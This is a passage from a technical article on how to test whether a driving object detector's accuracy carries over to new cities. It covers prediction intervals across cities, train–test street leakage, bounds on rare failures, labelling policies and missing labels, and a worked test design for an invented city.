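The table shows how the half-width changes with the number of cities if s stays at 0.043.

| Cities tested | t | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 0.12 |
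| 10 | 2.26 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.09 |

With two cities and a mean recall of 0.88, the interval would run from 0.21 to 1.00, which is almost uninformative. One city gives no interval because a single score has no spread, so the one European city in the AI City Challenge can't show what to expect in another. Beyond about ten cities, adding more barely narrows the interval, because the remaining width reflects real differences between cities.

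Filming more in each city helps only a little. If every city's recall has a standard error of 0.02, removing that error completely would reduce s from 0.043 to about 0.038.

Even the interval from 0.73 to 1.00 is probably optimistic. It is based on a normal distribution of recall across cities, which can't be quite right because recall can't exceed 1. Using the log-odds of recall, ln(recall / (1 − recall)), avoids impossible values and gives an interval from 0.65 to 0.97, but four cities are too few to show which calculation is better.

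Medical researchers use prediction intervals to forecast a treatment's effect in a new study. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a stricter version, with n − 2 degrees of freedom. In the four-city example, this version would raise t to 4.30 and reduce the lower end of the interval to 0.67. With two cities, it would give no interval.

### Why the choice of cities matters

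All these intervals assume that the tested cities and the new one resemble random draws from the same population of cities. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes this condition as exchangeability, which conformal prediction also requires of calibration objects.

Companies rarely choose test cities at random. They tend to film near their offices, or where the weather is good and local authorities are helpful. Suppose a company tests in three dry, sunny cities with wide streets and gets recalls of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The prediction interval runs from 0.86 to 0.96, much narrower than the one from four more varied cities. The detector could still have a recall of 0.70 in a crowded city during the monsoon. The interval is narrow because the three cities are alike, and the formula doesn't account for how much the new city differs from them.

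In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the right error bar depends on how researchers chose the sample and which population they want to describe, so the data alone can't determine it. Adjusting for clusters, such as cities, makes sense when researchers have sampled some clusters at random and want to describe the others too.

If a company will operate only in the four cities it tested, the variation between cities doesn't add uncertainty. The company can report recall for each city, with error bars computed by resampling drives. The wide prediction interval applies when the company makes a claim about a fifth city.

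### Streets that appear in both training and test data

Test videos can be recorded months after the training videos and still show the same streets. A model may then score well partly because it has memorised those streets. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes it from a more obvious form, in which nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets.

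The best-known measurements come from online mapping, where a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a vehicle from its current sensor readings. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how close each validation and test sample in two popular datasets was to the nearest training sample. They then re-split the data so that training and test samples came from different streets, and retrained existing mapping models. The table includes the mAP scores of one of these models, MapTRv2. A predicted line counts as correct in this metric if it lies close enough to the true line.

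| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Boston, Singapore | six US cities |
| Area covered | about 5 km² | 17 km² |
| Validation samples within 5 m of a training sample | 79.4% | 45.0% |
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| mAP, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| mAP, separate streets | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| mAP, separate cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, the score fell by nearly two-thirds when the test streets were new. The model's drawings also suggest that it had memorized streets. In one example, a model trained on the original split correctly drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the camera images, although it used no earlier frames.

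Another experiment shows how leakage can make extra frames look valuable. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its mAP by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test streets were separate. The extra frames mainly helped the model memorise streets that reappeared in the test set.

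### How much leakage affects detectors

Overlap between training and test streets can affect the test results of an object detector. *Polymap* (2025) argues that it doesn't, since cars and pedestrians move, unlike road edges, and different objects may be on the same road at different times. A detector can't have memorized a pedestrian who wasn't there during training, but it can learn that the figure outside a particular shop is a poster, and avoid a false box there in the test. Some objects also stay in place for days, such as traffic cones and barriers, which are two of the ten scored classes in nuScenes.

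*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. They trained SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, maps the road and plans the vehicle's path, once on the original nuScenes split and once on the split whose training and evaluation videos come from separate streets. Detection mAP was 0.418 on the original split and 0.328 on the separate-street split, a fall of 22%, and the mapping score fell by 59%.

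The detection result suggests that familiar streets help detectors too, though much less than they help mapping models. But the two versions were tested on different scenes, and the new split's scenes may simply have been harder. Lilja and colleagues balanced that split for weather and time of day, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Poh and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment, on planning, by testing both versions of each model on the same scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but one had often trained on other drives through the same places. For the planner DiffusionDrive, that version scored 6.9 points out of 100 higher than the other where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. Elsewhere it scored only 0.7 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.9. Repeating the experiment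 with detection scores would show how much detectors gain from familiar streets.

Leaking whole test images into the training set has a clearer effect on detection. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, trained a YOLOv7 detector on five sequences of street and highway images and tested it on 1,790 images from two others. They then replaced some training images with copies of randomly chosen test images, keeping the training set the same size. The detector's mAP rose from 0.486 to 0.595 when they copied 10% of the test images, to 0.701 with 20%, and to 0.835 with all of them.

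The copied images can't explain all of the first increase. If the detector had reached 0.835 on the copied 10% and stayed at 0.486 on the rest, its overall score would have been about 0.52, though this is only an estimate because AP isn't an exact average over images. The rest of the gain probably came from other test images that were close neighbours of the copied ones. Randomly splitting a video's frames between training and test sets would have the same effect, even without exact duplicates.

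Babu and colleagues also split KITTI's labelled images by file number and found 851 pairs of training and test images with the same perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. They conclude that studies using KITTI have a systematic error, but their result applies only to splits like theirs, not to KITTI's official test images, which they left out.

Leakage can also enter through a component trained earlier for another purpose. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2020) examined detectors that first estimate the distance to every pixel and then use those distances to find cars in 3D. The distance network had trained on 1,226 of the 3,769 images in KITTI's detection validation set. One detector, PatchNet, had an average precision of 18.2 on the validation images and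 8.7 on the official test images.

Simonelli and colleagues retrained the distance network without images taken within 200 metres of the detection images. PatchNet's validation score fell by 7.7 points, to 10.6, but its test score fell by only 1.3, to 7.4. About 6 points of the original validation score therefore seem to have come from leakage. The remaining gap between the two scores was larger than usual for detectors that use camera images directly, and they suspect that similar-looking streets are part of the reason.

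Leakage can distort a comparison between cities. If the training data for the target city's own detector includes the test streets, that detector scores too high, and the transfer loss of a detector from elsewhere looks larger than it is. A shortage of local training data has the opposite effect because it lowers the local detector's score, so the two errors may partly cancel without anyone noticing.

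It is sometimes appropriate for training and test videos to share streets. A taxi service that will drive only on the streets in its training data should test on those streets, using videos from later dates. The result can't support a claim about other streets.

### How engineers find overlapping data

In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers and other specialists at a car maker. One described pooling the images from all the vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation, which puts neighbouring frames in both sets. Another had found drives through the same place in opposite directions. Software that compares images could easily miss such a pair because the views look different, but GPS positions would reveal it. The engineers used both checks.

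Dataset publishers can measure overlap in the same way. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset from the Indian city of Bhopal, reports that 35.0% of its test route lies within 5 metres of a training route, compared with 6.7% of its validation route. An evaluator with such figures can score familiar and unfamiliar streets separately without retraining the model. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports separate scores of this kind for a mapping model that also uses aerial images. On nuScenes, the model's mAP for maps covering 100 by 50 metres was 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it.

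### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a detector fails in a share p of encounters, the probability that n independent encounters pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent encounters with no failures. With one failure, the evaluator needs about 47,000 encounters, and with two, about 63,000.

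An encounter here means one road user coming into or near the vehicle's path, from first appearance to last. Counting frames instead would overstate the evidence. If each encounter lasts 20 frames, 30,000 frames contain only 1,500 encounters, and the upper bound is 1 in 500. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may also be harmless if the detector finds the same person a tenth of a second later. *The missing link* (2021) therefore defines dangerous errors as sequences of mistakes, such as a series of wrong positions that makes an oncoming car seem slower than it is. An evaluator might count an encounter as a failure if the detector misses the person for a full second within braking distance.

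Even different pedestrians don't always provide independent evidence. Ten people who cross together in front of a low sun count as closer to one encounter than ten, because the same glare affects how the detector sees all of them.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the same bound to lidar detection and requires enough independent frames or recordings for each condition separately. Rare combinations of conditions therefore require a lot of data. If 3% of pedestrians are children and 20% of encounters happen at night, about 0.6% of encounters involve a child at night. Collecting 30,000 such encounters would take about 5 million pedestrian encounters.

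A detector that meets the requirement can also fail the test by bad luck. One that fails in 1 of every 20,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. One that fails in 1 of every 100,000 has a 74% chance.

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

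Testing a detector and its backup separately is enough only if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 1,000 encounters and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million, and engineers could show this by testing each system on a few thousand encounters. But if the failures have a correlation of just 0.1, both systems fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that proving better-than-human perception would take billions of frames even with weakly correlated systems. Darkness or an unfamiliar city can make a detector and its backup fail together, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

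Today's detectors miss pedestrians so often that their miss rates can be measured with fairly small tests. About 860 independent encounters are enough to measure a 10% miss rate to within 2 points. Showing that a dangerous failure almost never happens takes a far larger test.

Thirty thousand encounters without a failure in one city put an upper limit on the failure rate only in that city. For a claim about new cities, they count as one observation. If a company tests a detector in four randomly chosen cities and it meets its safety target in all of them, the same reasoning gives (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, where p is the upper limit on the share of cities where it would miss the target. That share could be as high as 53%. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 randomly chosen cities, with the target met in every one.

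## How labelling rules and labelling errors distort comparisons

Testing in more cities only helps if hits and misses mean the same thing in each of them. That depends on the label policy, which means the written rules on which objects annotators should box, how small or hidden those objects may be, and which class they get. If two cities' labels follow different policies, or one city's annotators overlook more objects, a detector can score differently in the two cities even though it works equally well in both, or score the same even though it works much worse in one.

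### One street, two label policies

Datasets differ in whether a cyclist counts as one object or two. Cityscapes has separate classes for the rider and the bicycle. Nair and colleagues point out that nuScenes combines a motorcycle and its rider into a single object, while Mapillary Vistas splits riders into "bicyclist" and "motorcyclist".

Suppose a detector has learned to draw a single "rider" box around a cyclist and bicycle together, but the test labels have separate boxes for the rider and the bicycle. Seen from the side, the detector's box is about 1.8 metres wide and 1.8 metres high. If the labelled rider box inside it is 0.7 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, the IoU between the two is (0.7 × 1.5) / (1.8 × 1.8) = 0.32. The scoring program records a false box and two misses, even though the detector located the cyclist correctly. Seen from behind, both boxes are about 0.6 metres wide,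 so the IoU is 0.83 and the rider counts as found. The penalty is therefore larger in a city where more cyclists cross in front of the camera.

Datasets also often differ in how they label vans. *Utilizing dataset affinity prediction in object detection to assess training data* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) lists the vehicle classes of several traffic datasets. DETRAC and VisDrone have a class for vans, but UAVDT has only cars, trucks and buses, so its annotators had to put vans in another class or leave them out. The researchers avoided the problem by merging all the vehicle classes into "vehicle".

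Suppose a city has 800 cars, 150 vans and 50 trucks, and a detector finds 90% of each but labels vans "car". If the annotators also label vans "car", recall is 90% for both cars and trucks. If they label vans "truck", there are 200 labelled trucks and only 45 of them count as detected, so truck recall is 22.5%. The 135 vans the detector found also count as false car detections.

A minimum size for labelled objects can have a similar effect. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall and 60% of those between 25 and 40 pixels, and the shorter group makes up 30% of all pedestrians in the two groups. Its recall is 95% if annotators box only the taller group and 84.5% if they box both. Through the 65-degree lens described earlier, an adult is 40 pixels tall at about 43 metres and 25 pixels tall at about 68 metres.

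Policies also differ on people who are partly hidden, for instance behind a parked car.

| Policy for a half-hidden pedestrian | Detector finds the person | Detector misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a box that counts | hit | miss |
| Mark the area as one to ignore | no effect | no effect |
| Leave the person unlabelled | false box | no effect |

A detector's failure to find a hidden pedestrian counts as a miss only if the labelling rules require a box around that person. If annotators ignore hidden people in a city with cars parked along every kerb, the score will leave out the pedestrians who make that city difficult.

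### The same images with new labels

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores change when only the labels change. They paid annotators to relabel KITTI, Cityscapes and two general photograph collections, COCO and Pascal VOC. Three people searched each image for each class and marked every object with a point. Two others drew or corrected the boxes, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object. The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

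| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |

RT-DETR-L scored 40 points higher on KITTI than on Cityscapes with the original labels, but 15 points lower with the new ones. The new labels therefore reversed the comparison between Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, and the Cityscapes cities.

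The first three detectors were trained on each dataset's original labels. KITTI's annotators left distant or crowded objects unlabelled in "don't care" regions, so a detector trained on KITTI probably learns not to box such objects. The new labels include them, so each one the detector leaves unboxed now counts as a miss.

The added objects can't explain the whole drop. If RT-DETR-L had matched all the labels it matched before and none of the new ones, its score would have been roughly 47. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from where annotators drew the box edges. The relabelling produced 7,167 KITTI boxes that overlapped an original box with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.

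Relabelling changed the gap between datasets less for Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that had not been trained on either dataset's labels. It scored 5 points lower on KITTI than on Cityscapes with the original labels, and 4 points lower with the new ones.

Labelling rules also complicate the measurement of transfer loss, because the baseline detector, trained on data from the target city, learns both the city's streets and its annotators' habits. If the source city's labels follow different rules, some of the measured loss comes from that difference.

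### Scoring when class lists differ

A detector trained on one dataset often has class names that don't match those in the dataset it is tested on. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dealing with this in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. Shared-class scoring uses only the classes that both datasets have and discards all other predictions. Nearest-meaning scoring keeps every prediction and its box, but changes the class to the most similar name in the test set's list. Similarity is measured with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and a name must score at least 0.6 to count.

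Researchers trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each of four datasets (COCO, Objects365, Cityscapes and BDD100K) and tested each version on all four. Matching labels by nearest meaning during scoring raised mAP in all 12 transfers between different datasets, but only by 0.012 to 0.036.

On average, the detectors scored 0.319 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.125 on the other datasets with shared-class scoring. Nearest-meaning scoring raised the 0.125 to 0.148, which recovers about 12% of the drop.

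These averages are safer to use than individual results. The paper's tables have test sets in rows and training sets in columns, but some entries are described the other way round in the text. According to the table headings, a detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, and one trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025 on BDD100K. The headings are more plausible than the text because BDD100K is much more varied, and the averages are the same either way. The paper also reports 0.58 in a side experiment for a transfer that scores 0.132 in the main table.

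Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that differences in the images account for most of the loss in the hardest transfers. They may be right, but their test can't show it, because neither scoring method changes which objects annotators boxed. The other 88% still includes any effect of different size limits, different rules for hidden objects, and missing labels.

Each method can also give misleading scores in a new city. Shared-class scoring drops auto-rickshaws from the test if the training data had no such class, so a detector can miss every one without lowering its score. Nearest-meaning scoring keeps them, but it compares only names. If a detector calls an African minibus "car" and the annotators called it "bus", the prediction still counts as wrong because both names are already on the list.

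### Objects that nobody labelled

Even under a single labelling policy, annotators overlook some objects. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators box 900 of them. The detector finds 810 of those 900 and 20 of the 100 they missed. Its measured recall is 810 / 900 = 90%, but its true recall is 830 / 1,000 = 83%.

In general, if c is the share of objects that annotators boxed,

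measured recall − true recall = (1 − c) × (recall on labelled objects − recall on unlabelled objects)

which here is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07. The bias would be zero if the detector found unlabelled people as often as labelled ones. That is unlikely, because a small or half-hidden person is hard for both people and detectors to see.

Missing labels lower a detector's measured precision, because boxes around unlabelled pedestrians count as false. If a detector draws 810 boxes that match labelled pedestrians, 20 around pedestrians the annotators missed, and 40 around posters and lamp posts, its measured precision is 810 / 870 = 93%, although 830 of its boxes (95%) are correct.

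The bias matters most when it differs between cities. In a second city, annotators might box only 750 of 1,000 pedestrians, while the detector again finds 90% of the labelled people and 20% of the unlabelled people.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians labelled | 900 | 750 |
| Labelled pedestrians found | 810 | 675 |
| Unlabelled pedestrians found | 20 | 50 |
| Measured recall | 90% | 90% |
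| True recall | 83% | 72.5% |

The detector misses far more people in the second city, but the scores are identical. Careful labelling can also make recall appear to fall when it hasn't. If annotators in a third city box everyone and the detector's true recall is 83%, as in the first, its measured recall will be 7 points lower than in the first city.

Annotators are likely to miss more in dark footage, because a pedestrian who barely stands out from the road is hard for both the annotator and the detector to pick out. They may also miss unfamiliar vehicles. Someone who has never seen a cargo tricycle may mistake a parked one for a market stall and leave it unlabelled, and a detector trained only on footage from the few countries that person knows may well make the same mistake. Annotators often work far from the streets they label. Penquitt and colleagues, for example, hired a company in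 India to label their mostly German driving images.

### What label audits have found

Direct evidence on missing labels comes mainly from KITTI and Cityscapes, which show daytime streets in and around Germany. Experts working with Penquitt and colleagues searched 600 random KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes validation images for visible objects. The original labels omitted 41.5% of the objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. Wrong classes were much rarer, affecting 3.4% of the sampled labels in KITTI and 2.4% in Cityscapes.

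The KITTI figure overstates how careless the annotators were, because it includes objects they deliberately left out. The next table shows how the number of missing boxes across all 7,481 images falls when "missing" is defined more narrowly.

| Objects counted | Missing boxes | Relative to the 39,597 original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, any size | 22,710 | 57% |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 17% |
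| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Also at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |

KITTI's labels are nearly complete for large, clearly visible objects, but a claim about distant pedestrians would rest on very incomplete labels.

In Cityscapes, relabelling the validation images changed the bicycle count most. It rose by 59%, partly because the original annotators had marked some rows of parked bicycles as groups. The car count fell by 13%, mainly because the new labels include an object only if most annotators agreed on its class.

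Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Under their strictest main criteria, 18% of pedestrians had no label or a badly fitting one. Badly fitting boxes made up more than half of these errors, so the share of pedestrians with no label at all was closer to 10%. Under the loosest criteria, which included tiny figures, "don't care" regions and people the annotators were less sure about, the share with missing or badly fitting labels was 49%.

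The new labels have errors too. Experts reviewed 849 KITTI boxes that were in the original labels but not in the 2026 ones, and judged 594 to be real objects that the relabelling had missed. They estimated that the new KITTI labels still lacked 11.6% of visible objects.

### Label errors in tests of safety checks

An alarm that predicts missed objects is trained and tested against labels, so missing labels distort both steps. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian whom the annotators also overlooked, the frame counts as error-free. Such frames train the alarm not to go off, and in testing, a correct alarm on one counts as a false alarm.

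In two of the KITTI frames where LFA raised false alarms, the labels omitted distant vehicles and a bicycle. Keser and Knoll suggest that such alarms can reveal gaps in the labels. But the detector had found these objects, so the two frames don't show that LFA detected a real miss by the detector. Relabelling all the false-alarm frames would show how many of the alarms were right.

To test a check for unfamiliar objects, researchers often use images that supposedly contain none of the detector's classes, and count an error whenever the check accepts a detection as familiar. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the image sets commonly used for this and found that about 13% of the objects detected in them belonged to familiar classes, such as cars.

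Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on such a set, 130 of them around familiar objects. A perfect check would accept those 130 and reject the rest, but its measured error rate would be 13% instead of zero. If the detector found fewer of the familiar objects, the check's measured error rate would be lower.

Unfamiliar objects can also appear in the images meant to contain only familiar ones, where He and colleagues found objects such as penguins and camels. Engineers usually set the check's threshold so that it accepts 95% of detections on these images, which means rejecting 50 of every 1,000. If 30 of those 1,000 detections are of unfamiliar objects, a good check rejects them first and then rejects only 20 of the 970 familiar ones, or about 2% instead of the intended 5%. The threshold is then too lenient and lets through more unfamiliar objects on the road.

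Removing images with familiar labels may not remove every familiar object. For detectors trained on BDD100K, *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) uses the 1,880 COCO images that remained after those with familiar objects were removed. If that removal relied on COCO's own labels, images with an unlabelled car could remain. The 2026 relabelling of COCO's validation images found 24% more cars and 51% more people than the original labels, although some of the extra people had been inside boxes drawn around whole crowds.

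Other test sets have similar faults. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes photographs of dining tables in which annotators labelled only the cutlery, glasses and food, so a detector that correctly reports the table appears to have made an error. In image classification, *In or Out?* (2023) hand-checked 400 random images from each of several common test sets and found familiar classes in more than half of the images in two sets, compared with 2.5% and 4.9% in the two cleanest.

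Almost every frame of driving video contains a car or a person, so a set of street images containing only unfamiliar objects would be small and unrepresentative. Labelling each object, rather than each image, as familiar or unfamiliar would let researchers test a safety check on ordinary traffic.

### Automatic labels

The main reason to label with a large model instead of people is to save annotators' time. In the 2025 pedestrian study, annotators took 44 seconds on average to find and draw a box, and the fastest way of confirming that it contained a pedestrian took another 38. Taking the boxes from a detector removes the first step and cuts the total by about half. Penquitt and colleagues found that most methods of this kind could recover 150 to 200 missing or badly fitting labels in no more annotator time than the fastest fully human method.

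Quick confirmation can undo the benefit. In the 38-second version, 11 people answered a single question, whether the object was a pedestrian, and this introduced several hundred new errors. In the most careful version, people answered separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and the researchers collected more answers when people disagreed. This took 125 seconds per box.

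Grounding DINO's results suggest that large models are not yet accurate enough to replace human labellers on these images. Its mAP on the new labels was only 39.4 for KITTI and 43.8 for Cityscapes. Newer models may do better, but accuracy isn't the only concern when the labels are used to test another detector.

Suppose a street has 1,000 pedestrians, and an automatic labeller and the detector each find 850. If their errors are independent, the detector finds 85% of the 850 labelled people, and its measured recall is correct. But if both miss the same 120 people, the detector finds 820 of the 850 labelled ones. Its measured recall is then 96%, which puts its miss rate under 4% when the true rate is 15%.

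A detector and the model that labels its test data are likely to make the same errors if they were trained on similar images, especially in a city unfamiliar to both. If both mistake a poster for a pedestrian, the detector's false box counts as correct. A better detector can also lose points, because each pedestrian it finds that the labeller missed counts as a false box. A labeller that uses extra information, such as lidar or later frames in which a hidden person steps into view, should share fewer errors with a camera detector.

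Asking people to check the automatic boxes removes many false ones, but it can't restore an object that no model proposed. In one comparison in the 2025 study, 330 pedestrians had missing or badly fitting labels. The proposals from one detector, YOLOX, covered 186 of them, and those from another, Cascade R-CNN, covered 260.

Annotators also tend to accept suggested labels. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators classify the same objects with and without a suggested class. The suggestion raised that class's share of the votes by 6 percentage points on Cityscapes and 17 on COCO's kitchen objects, but not on KITTI. Annotators took about twice as long without suggestions.

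### Labelling practices that make cities comparable

The labelling policy should be written before labelling starts, and it should be the same for every city. KITTI and COCO have no explicit published policy, so Penquitt and colleagues had to infer the rules from the existing boxes. A policy for several cities also needs pictures of local vehicles, with a decision on how to label each one. Labelling minibuses the same way in every city matters more than whether they count as buses.

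Two people should independently label at least a sample of frames from each city. Their agreement shows how far to trust a difference in scores. If they agree on 95% of buses in the source city but only 70% in the target city, a 10-point drop in bus recall could come entirely from the labels. Averaging agreement over all cities and classes would hide this gap, because most objects are cars.

Double labelling also gives an estimate of how many objects both people missed. If one annotator boxes n₁ objects, the other n₂, and m objects appear in both sets, then

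estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

For example, if two people box 800 and 750 pedestrians in the same footage and 650 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 800 × 750 / 650, or about 923. Together they boxed 900, so about 23 have no box. The formula assumes that the two people miss pedestrians independently. Both tend to miss the same small or dark figures, so the true number missed is probably higher.

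A third person should settle disagreements, and the dataset should keep the original votes. In the 2025 study, 341 pedestrians outside "don't care" regions had no label when at least half of the annotators' judgement had to favour "pedestrian", and 121 when the requirement was 80%. Evaluators can use the votes to check whether a gap between cities depends on such borderline cases.

To find objects that nobody boxed, new annotators should search a random sample of frames from each city, at first without seeing the existing boxes, which may discourage a thorough search. On the Cityscapes training images, where annotators saw the original boxes and only added to them, they found missing objects equal to 7.6% of the original labels. On the validation images, where they started without boxes, the figure was 12.2%. The two sets show different cities, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

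Software can't replace this search yet. The best automatic method in the 2026 study ranked the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. At its best setting, it found 62% of the label errors in KITTI and 44% of those in Cityscapes, and most of its suggestions for Cityscapes were wrong.

Evaluators can also use the search to correct a score. If it shows that annotators boxed 90% of pedestrians and that the detector finds 20% of those they missed, evaluators can correct a measured recall of 90% to 83%.

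Careful labelling is affordable for a test set. Labelling 1,000 images in seven classes would take about 100 hours at the average speeds that Penquitt and colleagues recorded on KITTI. This assumes three searches, two passes over each box and 11 votes on its class, and excludes expert review and extra votes on ambiguous objects. At the €4.50 an hour the researchers paid, the labelling would cost about €440.

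Every frame needs a recorded place and time. Mapillary Vistas came without coordinates. Nair and colleagues requested them from Mapillary's servers but could recover only about half, so they had to leave the other images out of their comparison. The time of recording lets an evaluator compare label errors by day and by night. Time and location together show which frames came from the same drive.

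## Designing a test that supports a claim about a new city

Norhaven is an invented coastal city with a crowded old centre, quieter outer districts and frequent rain. A company wants to run driverless cars there using a camera-based object detector trained on data from other cities, with an alarm that warns when the detector misses an object. To show that the detector and alarm together are safe enough for Norhaven, the company needs a claim specific enough that a test could show it to be false.

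### Writing the claim

| Part of the claim | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Norhaven's public roads with limits up to 50 km/h, at all hours, in dry weather or rain |
| Object class | pedestrians in the car's lane or about to enter it |
| Distance | 40 metres, or where the person comes into view if that is closer |
| Measure | share of pedestrian encounters that the detector misses and the alarm does not flag |
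| Settings | one detector version, one confidence threshold, one alarm threshold |
| Limits | 4% across the city and 10% in any combination of district, light and weather, with the alarm on for at most 2% of driving time |
| Confidence level | 95% |

The 40-metre distance is based on the car's speed. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in a second. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 31 metres to stop. If the detector misses someone for one second from 40 metres, only 26 metres remain, which is too short to stop. Annotators therefore label five frames spread over that second, and an encounter counts as missed if none of the five has a matching box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

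A box of any road-user class counts as a match, because the car brakes for all of them. Cyclists and motorcyclists need separate claims in the same form.

### Drawing the drives

The company starts with a list of every road the service will use and how much it plans to drive there in each hour. It divides this plan into eight strata by combining district (centre or outer), time (day or night) and weather (dry or rain). Within each stratum, software randomly draws starting points, times and 30-minute routes, with a higher chance of selecting roads and hours that have more planned driving. Drivers don't choose the streets themselves because they might avoid difficult ones, such as a market street where vans block the lane. If a road is closed, the team takes the next route the software drew.

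The team can't schedule rain, so it keeps separate random lists for wet days and wet nights and works down the relevant list when it rains.

If the company spread 500 drives in proportion to its plan, only 15 would cover the centre on rainy nights, with about 60 pedestrian encounters. It therefore oversamples the rare strata and corrects for this afterwards with a weight:

weight = share of planned driving / share of test drives

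Rainy nights in the centre make up 3% of planned driving and 12% of test drives, so each of those test drives gets a weight of 0.25. A dry daytime drive in the centre gets a weight of 3.

The company uses another 30 drives as a pilot to write the label policy, including how to label local vehicles, and to set or recalibrate thresholds. It freezes the detector, thresholds, label policy and analysis before anyone looks at the test footage, and keeps the pilot footage out of the results.

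The 500 test drives take 250 hours, including 90 hours on rainy nights. Three cars driving four hours a night could finish the rainy-night driving in eight nights, but spreading it over twenty or more would provide more independent evidence. Two people separately watch all the footage to find encounters, which takes 500 hours. If they find 2,400 encounters, labelling five frames of each means 12,000 boxes. Drawing each box twice takes about 290 hours at the 44 seconds per box that Penquitt and colleagues measured. The whole job would cost roughly €3,600 at the wage Penquitt and colleagues paid, not including a third person's time to settle disagreements. Running the cars would probably cost much more.

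### Reading the results

Here are invented results for the 500 drives.

| Stratum | Share of planned driving | Drives | Weight | Encounters | Missed | Missed and not flagged | Unflagged miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, day, dry | 30% | 50 | 3 | 600 | 24 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Centre, day, rain | 6% | 30 | 1 | 240 | 12 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Centre, night, dry | 12% | 40 | 1.5 | 240 | 18 | 9 | 3.8% |
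| Centre, night, rain | 3% | 60 | 0.25 | 240 | 48 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Outer, day, dry | 30% | 60 | 2.5 | 360 | 18 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Outer, day, rain | 6% | 60 | 0.5 | 240 | 12 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Outer, night, dry | 10% | 80 | 0.625 | 240 | 16 | 8 | 3.3% |
| Outer, night, rain | 3% | 120 | 0.125 | 240 | 36 | 24 | 10.0% |

The citywide rate is

Σ (weight × unflagged misses) / Σ (weight × encounters) = 96.5 / 3,660 = 2.6%

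Without the weights, the rate would be higher, at 104 / 2,400 = 4.3%, because rainy nights make up a much larger share of the sample than they would of the service's driving. With a design effect of 1.5 to account for correlation between encounters in the same drive, the 95% upper bound on the weighted rate is 3.4%, so the citywide part of the claim holds.

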